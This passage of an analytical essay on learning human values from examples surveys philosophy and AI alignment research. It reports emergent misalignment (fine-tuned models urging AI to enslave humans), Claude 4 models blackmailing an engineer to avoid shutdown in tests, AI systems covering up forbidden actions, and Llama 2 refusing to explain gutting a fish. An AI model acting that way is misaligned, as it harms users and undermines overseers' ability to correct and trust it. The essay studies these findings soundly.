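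This doesn't prove that outsiders must fail. Tsu points out that McDowell claims only that the cases need not share a natural pattern, and a foreigner can study the people as well as the dances. Tsu also asks what Jackson, Pettit and Smith mean by similarity. Jadeite and nephrite are different minerals that both count as jade, and whether they are alike depends on the measure. One has to choose a measure before saying whether the things a word covers share a pattern, and Davis's account also begins with that choice.

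According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argue that a wise person can judge a full range of new situations only if a finite number of considerations count as reasons and interact in regular ways. Critics reply that this overestimates the reach of practical wisdom, which might fail in utterly novel circumstances. If the critics are right, human success with familiar cases is weak evidence of a pattern in unfamiliar ones, which are the cases that worried Yudkowsky.

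Väyrynen questions whether shapelessness has anything to do with values in particular. It may be impossible to say what all painful things have in common without using the idea of pain, but "painful" isn't an evaluative word. Biologists classify the structures of organisms by their role in development, and these structures may have no common genetic or molecular description, since removing a gene sometimes makes no difference. Even "horse" and "red" are hard to define in other terms. So the lack of a neutral definition for "cruel" is no special reason to think that cruelty is harder to learn than horses. Shapelessness also differs from unnaturalness in Yudkowsky's sense, since the boundary of "horse" hardly moves when people's values change, even though the word may have no definition.

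Väyrynen adds that many evaluative words do have a pattern once the context is clear. Suppose a hiring committee agrees that a good philosopher needs clarity and originality above all, with rigour and carefulness counting for less. Someone who knows these qualities and their weights has a decent chance of judging the next candidate as the committee would. This supports Davis's claim that once people have settled what to compare, the rest is fairly orderly. The same limit applies, because the committee must first agree on the weights, and people can reasonably disagree about them.

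### Inferring values from other values

In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025), the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx looks for the pattern in the relations between a person's values. He starts from what he calls the value generalization problem. People care about far more outcomes than their behaviour can reveal, so a machine that learns from behaviour has to predict how they value the rest. The problem gets worse as machines become more capable, because they can bring about more outcomes that nobody has experienced.

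Statistics can solve part of the problem. Spotify uses data about other listeners to predict whether someone will enjoy an unfamiliar band. De Font-Reaulx doubts that this would work for highly personal situations, where other people's choices are a poor guide, and it cannot work for an outcome with no precedent. Yet people make such predictions easily. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin but is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom tonight. The cousin presumably values his health, which a scorpion would threaten.

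De Font-Reaulx concludes that human values are not irreducibly complex. Many of them are means to more basic ones, so a machine could infer them. If Miriam wants to avoid flu and believes that a vaccine helps, she will probably want the vaccine. A machine could also infer from her getting a flu shot that she wants to avoid flu. An ordinary utility function omits this connection, because it records how much she values each outcome but not that she values the vaccine for the sake of avoiding flu.

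His formula makes the total value of an outcome equal to its intrinsic value plus the difference it makes to other outcomes the person cares about:

V(o) = r(o) + Impact(o, x₁) + … + Impact(o, xₙ)

Here r(o) is the value of outcome o for its own sake. Each impact is the expected value of a further outcome if o happens, minus its expected value if o doesn't, using the person's own probability estimates. Suppose Miriam rates having flu at −100 and not having it at 0, and thinks the vaccine would cut her risk from 30% to 10%. Her expected value is −10 with the vaccine and −30 without it, so the vaccine is worth 20 to her. If she believed she was immune, the vaccine would be worth nothing to her.

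This is a good answer to the worry that every new situation needs its own label. It explains how a machine could know that people would hate an unprecedented catastrophe, since the catastrophe would destroy so much that they already value. But the inference doesn't determine r(o), the things people value for their own sake, and most of Yudkowsky's difficult categories concern those things. A machine could infer from Miriam's wish to live that she wants the vaccine, but not whether she would count as alive in Schiavo's condition, because that depends on what she values in being alive.

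De Font-Reaulx leaves open what a machine should do when a value rests on a false belief. For example, a man may want to smoke only because he thinks it barely affects his health. A model of his reasoning could predict both that he wants a cigarette now and that he wouldn't want one if he knew the facts, but those predictions wouldn't determine which preference the machine should serve.

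## What language models have learned about good and bad

Language models learn from a vast amount of human writing, much of it about how people should behave, so they can be used to test how much of a value can be learned from examples. There are three separate questions: whether a model counts the same things as good that people do, whether its judgments still match people's in new situations or when a machine searches hard for whatever scores highest, and whether the model acts on those judgments.

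### Barnett's case from GPT-4

In 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best language model, was probably on its way to solving value identification, the problem of giving a machine a usable function that distinguishes valuable outcomes from others. People at Yudkowsky's institute had often described this problem as hard. Yudkowsky's colleague there, Nate Soares, wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". In a 2017 talk, Soares described the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse tells an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room, and he called this a fairly realistic picture of AI.

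GPT-4 usually does what people mean and not just what they literally say, and Barnett found its answers to ethical questions generally reasonable. He expected that people would soon be able to ask a successor whether an outcome was good or bad, and use the answers as a value function about as reliable as an ordinary person's judgement.

Barnett's point was that anyone can read and use GPT-4's judgements. He did not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values, and he stressed that he was not accusing the institute of having expected AI not to understand them. Understanding isn't enough for value identification, because a machine that understood our values might lie about them or stay silent.

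Barnett suspected that the institute had expected machines to master language only just before they became generally intelligent, too late for that skill to help. In 2010, Yudkowsky applauded a remark that controlling the Earth's destiny would be only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence. If Barnett is right, this weakens the paperclip story. Yudkowsky's builder has to convey "paperclip" with a few labelled objects, whereas a language model has been trained on millions of sentences containing the word and has learned a good deal about why people want paperclips.

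Soares replied that the hard part is picking out concepts that would still be good if a superintelligence optimized for them, not resolving everyday dilemmas such as what to do when a woman in labour needs a lift and the car has a flat tyre. He didn't think ordinary people could pick out such concepts directly either. They would have to do it indirectly, for instance by telling the machine to pursue what careful humans would find worth pursuing. He thought referring the machine to a language model's idea of those humans would be much worse, because small flaws in the idea could lead to large differences in the outcome.

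Barnett answered that GPT-4 could do this nearly as well as ordinary people, and asked Soares to name something people could do that models still couldn't by, say, 2028. Soares predicted that a model trained only on text from before 1990 would not invent such indirect instructions when asked what superintelligent machines should do. He admitted that this was only loosely connected to the ability he had in mind. Barnett's request was fair, but ordinary human judgement is a better standard for an assistant than for a maximizer. The paperclip builder had ordinary judgement, and her mistake was not thinking of the molecular shapes.

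### Yudkowsky's reply

In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to a parable he had written in 2007, about a wish-granting device that gets a man's mother out of a burning building in ways the man never intended. Yudkowsky complained that people were citing the parable as proof that he had expected AI to have trouble understanding or predicting human values. He wrote that his point was about the algorithmic complexity of those values, which is roughly the length of the shortest program that would reproduce all of a person's judgements. This complexity matters because it measures how much information has to get into the machine's goals, however well the machine predicts people.

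Barnett replied that a working value function would largely remove this difficulty. Even if the function were very complicated inside, a builder could simply tell the machine to maximize whatever it scores highly. Yudkowsky answered that nobody can connect a function directly to an AI, because the function has to exist physically somewhere. If it is a person pressing a button, the machine can drug the person or seize the button, the same problem he had seen in Hibbard's reward for agreement. He thought a perfect evaluator might simplify some approaches, but they would still be too hard because nobody knows how to make an AI pursue a chosen thing. Barnett was more hopeful that supervisors could stay in control, since judging an answer tends to be easier than producing one and people can use other tools to help check.

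Another participant doubted that the complexity of human values matters much to Yudkowsky's argument. If it takes N bits to describe those values, a process that sets N bits at random has a 1 in 2^N chance of matching them. For 100 bits, or about a dozen typed characters, the chance is less than 1 in 10^30, so a builder with no control over a machine's goals would miss even a very simple target. Complexity would matter for a builder with partial control, who might manage a simple goal but not a complicated one. But developers already train machines to compute very complicated functions, including rough versions of human values, so the participant thought that any remaining difficulty lay in making such a function the machine's goal. This seems right, and it brings the two sides closer than they sound. Both accept that AI can understand human values, but they disagree about how much a good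 evaluator would help in building an AI that pursues them.

Each side can find support in *Magical Categories*, where Yudkowsky called the real problem "one of communication". That word fits Barnett's reading better, since communication concerns what the boundary is, and most of the post explains how examples fail to settle that. But the boundary Yudkowsky's builder tries to communicate will become the machine's goal, and Yudkowsky said only that training data can't *fully* mark it out. Language models' sensible answers to familiar questions don't refute this, but they show that training data can convey far more than the post led readers to expect.

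### Moral concepts inside the models

A model could give sensible answers to moral questions by copying how people talk about morality, without having any stable moral concepts. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for such concepts inside 14 models from four families. They used a psychological theory that divides morality into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They gave the models about 200 short scenarios for each of the five and recorded the activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. To find a "care" direction inside a model, for example, they subtracted the average activations for other scenarios from the average for care scenarios.

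Each of the five directions separated the relevant Reddit posts, as labelled by people, from a comparison group in all seven models that had not been trained as assistants. These models had therefore acquired the distinctions just by learning to predict text. Adding more or less of a direction to a model's activations also changed its answers to a moral questionnaire, and the change was steady and predictable for 68 of the 70 combinations of model and moral concern.

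This is good evidence that the concepts exist and affect what models write, but weaker evidence that their boundaries match ours. The separation was modest in places, with a guaranteed minimum of only 0.55 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yu and colleagues also kept only posts with a single label and high confidence, which removed most of the cases people would argue about.

### Emergent misalignment

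Some of the best evidence that models have a general concept of "bad" came from a project on whether models can describe their own behaviour. Jan Betley and colleagues had trained models to write insecure code, then asked them whether they were aligned with human values. The models gave themselves low ratings, so the team tested their behaviour. In 2025 they published the result as "emergent misalignment", meaning broad bad behaviour that appears after training on one narrow kind.

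The training set was 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that had security holes the user wasn't told about. After training on it, GPT-4o sometimes asserted that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice and acted deceptively in conversations unrelated to code. According to thezvi's *On Emergent Misalignment*, the rates were far below 100%, and even when asked what it would do as ruler of the world, the model gave a bad answer only about half the time. Researchers the team surveyed beforehand found such results highly surprising.

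The control experiments are most relevant to Yudkowsky's argument. Training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on insecure code when the user asked for it for a computer security class. A security hole that is harmless in a classroom exercise is harmful in a product whose owner doesn't know about it. The model evidently generalized from the relation between the code and the user's interests, not just from the code.

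In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI and also found it in models trained on bad advice in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. A model trained on incorrect car advice suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. The effect also appeared in a version of GPT-4o without safety training, which counts against the theory that the model just reverses the prohibitions its developers taught it. Rewarding a model for wrong answers also produced the effect, although a reward is a single number and conveys far less than a written example. Wang and colleagues took this as a sign that general misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it. Training on about 200 good examples was enough to reverse the effect of the insecure code.

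In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Soligo and colleagues looked for that representation. They subtracted a model's average activations on good responses from its average on bad ones to get a "misalignment" direction. They did this for models trained separately on insecure code, bad medical advice and reckless advice about extreme sports, and found that the directions had cosine similarities above 0.8. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. Two random directions in 5,120 dimensions, the size of one of their models, would typically score within a few hundredths of 0. Removing the direction restored good behaviour, and removing the same direction also worked in models trained on different bad data.

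Soligo and colleagues trained a model to give bad medical advice and behave well otherwise, but only by penalizing changes in its behaviour on other subjects. Without the penalty, training favoured bad behaviour in general. This general solution fitted the training data with smaller changes to the network and was more robust to disturbance. Yudkowsky argued that learning from examples depends on inductive bias, and this is a measured example of it. Here the bias favours a category that people would recognize, which he had given no reason to expect. Soligo and colleagues warn that they haven't tested whether their measures can predict how a model will generalize.

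It is hard to say what insecure code, dangerous medical advice and dreams of enslaving humanity have in common without using words like "harmful". A model that connects them seems to have learned the kind of pattern that McDowell doubted an outsider could pick up. But it may only have learned what villains are like, which is a pattern in human writing. A model can recognize a villain without knowing where people would place a difficult case. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, traced the relevant features in four models back to a million web documents and found recurring stories about villains and domination. The misaligned answers also fit this explanation, since most are cartoonishly evil.

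"Bad" also seems not to be one simple thing inside a model. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that training on insecure code tends to make models seek control and violate privacy, while training on bad advice makes them recommend harmful things directly. It also reports that measured rates change considerably with the judge and the threshold. The effect can be fragile too. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports that when the bad examples were mixed half and half with ordinary conversations, only one of six models became significantly misaligned, at a rate of 18%.

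### How far to trust the "goodness" direction

Yudkowsky hadn't predicted emergent misalignment, and his first reaction was that it was possibly the best AI news of 2025 so far. He reasoned that if training on insecure code makes a model bad in general, then its good qualities must be tangled together, and developers who train for one may change the others. He expected this to keep AIs useful for longer before they turned against people, but he didn't expect it to hold for a superintelligence, which he thought would untangle the concepts. Alex Turner drew the opposite lesson. He already thought it was fairly easy to make models helpful and harmless, and was instead surprised that narrow training could generalize in such an unwanted way.

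In *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, an online supplement to their book on the dangers of AI, Yudkowsky and Soares later doubted that the direction points at real goodness or would help with a superintelligence. It might, for example, give too much weight to social consensus and too little to uncomfortable truths, and a superintelligence that pushed the world as far as possible in that direction would probably not produce a good result. As evidence that models misjudge such trade-offs, they cite Llama 2, which refused to explain how to gut a fish on the grounds that it was unethical.

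That example is weak, because Llama 2 dates from 2023 and a developer can correct a mistake that anyone can see. The worry about extremes is harder to dismiss. Wang and colleagues limited how much they strengthened their directions so that no more than 10% of the model's answers became incoherent. Such experiments show how moderately strengthening a direction changes a model's text, but they can't show which possible world would score highest by the model's standard of goodness, and the molecular paperclips would appear in that highest-scoring world.

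The other reason is that a model can have a concept of goodness without being driven by it. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that light training can make a model profess either virtue or vice, and that ChatGPT has said people with psychosis should not be egged on, and has then egged them on. The experiments on emergent misalignment support this point. The trained models acted against their knowledge of what is good for a while, but they hadn't lost it, since 200 examples brought the good behaviour back.

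### Carrying moral training into new situations

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, found the same gap in 2025. In fictional test scenarios, its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. One recognized that its plan "could be considered blackmail" and went ahead anyway. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this mainly to gaps in the safety training. Nearly all of that training was ordinary chat, and the good behaviour it taught didn't carry over to the tests, where Claude worked as an agent that could send emails and use other tools.

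Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts of an AI resisting temptations very similar to those in their tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime. The average rate of misbehaviour across the tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the transcripts also included the AI's ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations worked as well as the best set of transcripts, even though the user faced the dilemma and Claude only gave advice. The model trained on these conversations also did better in a broader audit of its behaviour. In a separate experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave) and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

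These results are encouraging for teaching values through examples. Giving advice and resisting temptation look quite different, yet the model applied what it learned from one to the other. The reasons seem to have mattered more than the verdicts, which makes sense if many different boundaries fit the same verdicts and the reasons help rule some out.

The closest existing thing to Barnett's value function is probably a preference model, which is trained to predict which answers people will prefer. Developers use it to score a language model's answers during training. When Kutasov and colleagues used theirs to select the 10,000 transcripts, the result was even worse than the 15%. They think the preference model was poorly calibrated about how an AI should behave in this setting. This is less encouraging for Barnett's proposal, because a learned standard of good behaviour became unreliable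 in a fairly ordinary new situation, well short of anything a superintelligence might try. After noticing the failure, they were able to improve on the result with more careful training data.

Hardly anyone would defend blackmail or framing a colleague, so the tests measure whether a model respects a boundary people already agree on, not what it would do in a disputed case like Terri Schiavo's. Kutasov and colleagues also acknowledge that their tests can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations they didn't think of. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) has the same limit. In that study, AI agents devised training methods against ten known faults, including deception and flattery. The best methods carried over to a benchmark the agents hadn't used and to models up to 4.7 times larger, but the agents could improve their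 methods only because someone had already built a test for each fault.

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, writing as evhub (2025), called most current models "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future systems. He said he would probably trust what Claude 3 Opus would want after full reflection over what a median human would, though he thought it would be a close call.

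A year later, Jack Lindsey of the company's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, was more critical of the training itself. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. By then Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Newer models can also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so it is becoming harder to tell from a model's words which concept it is acting on.
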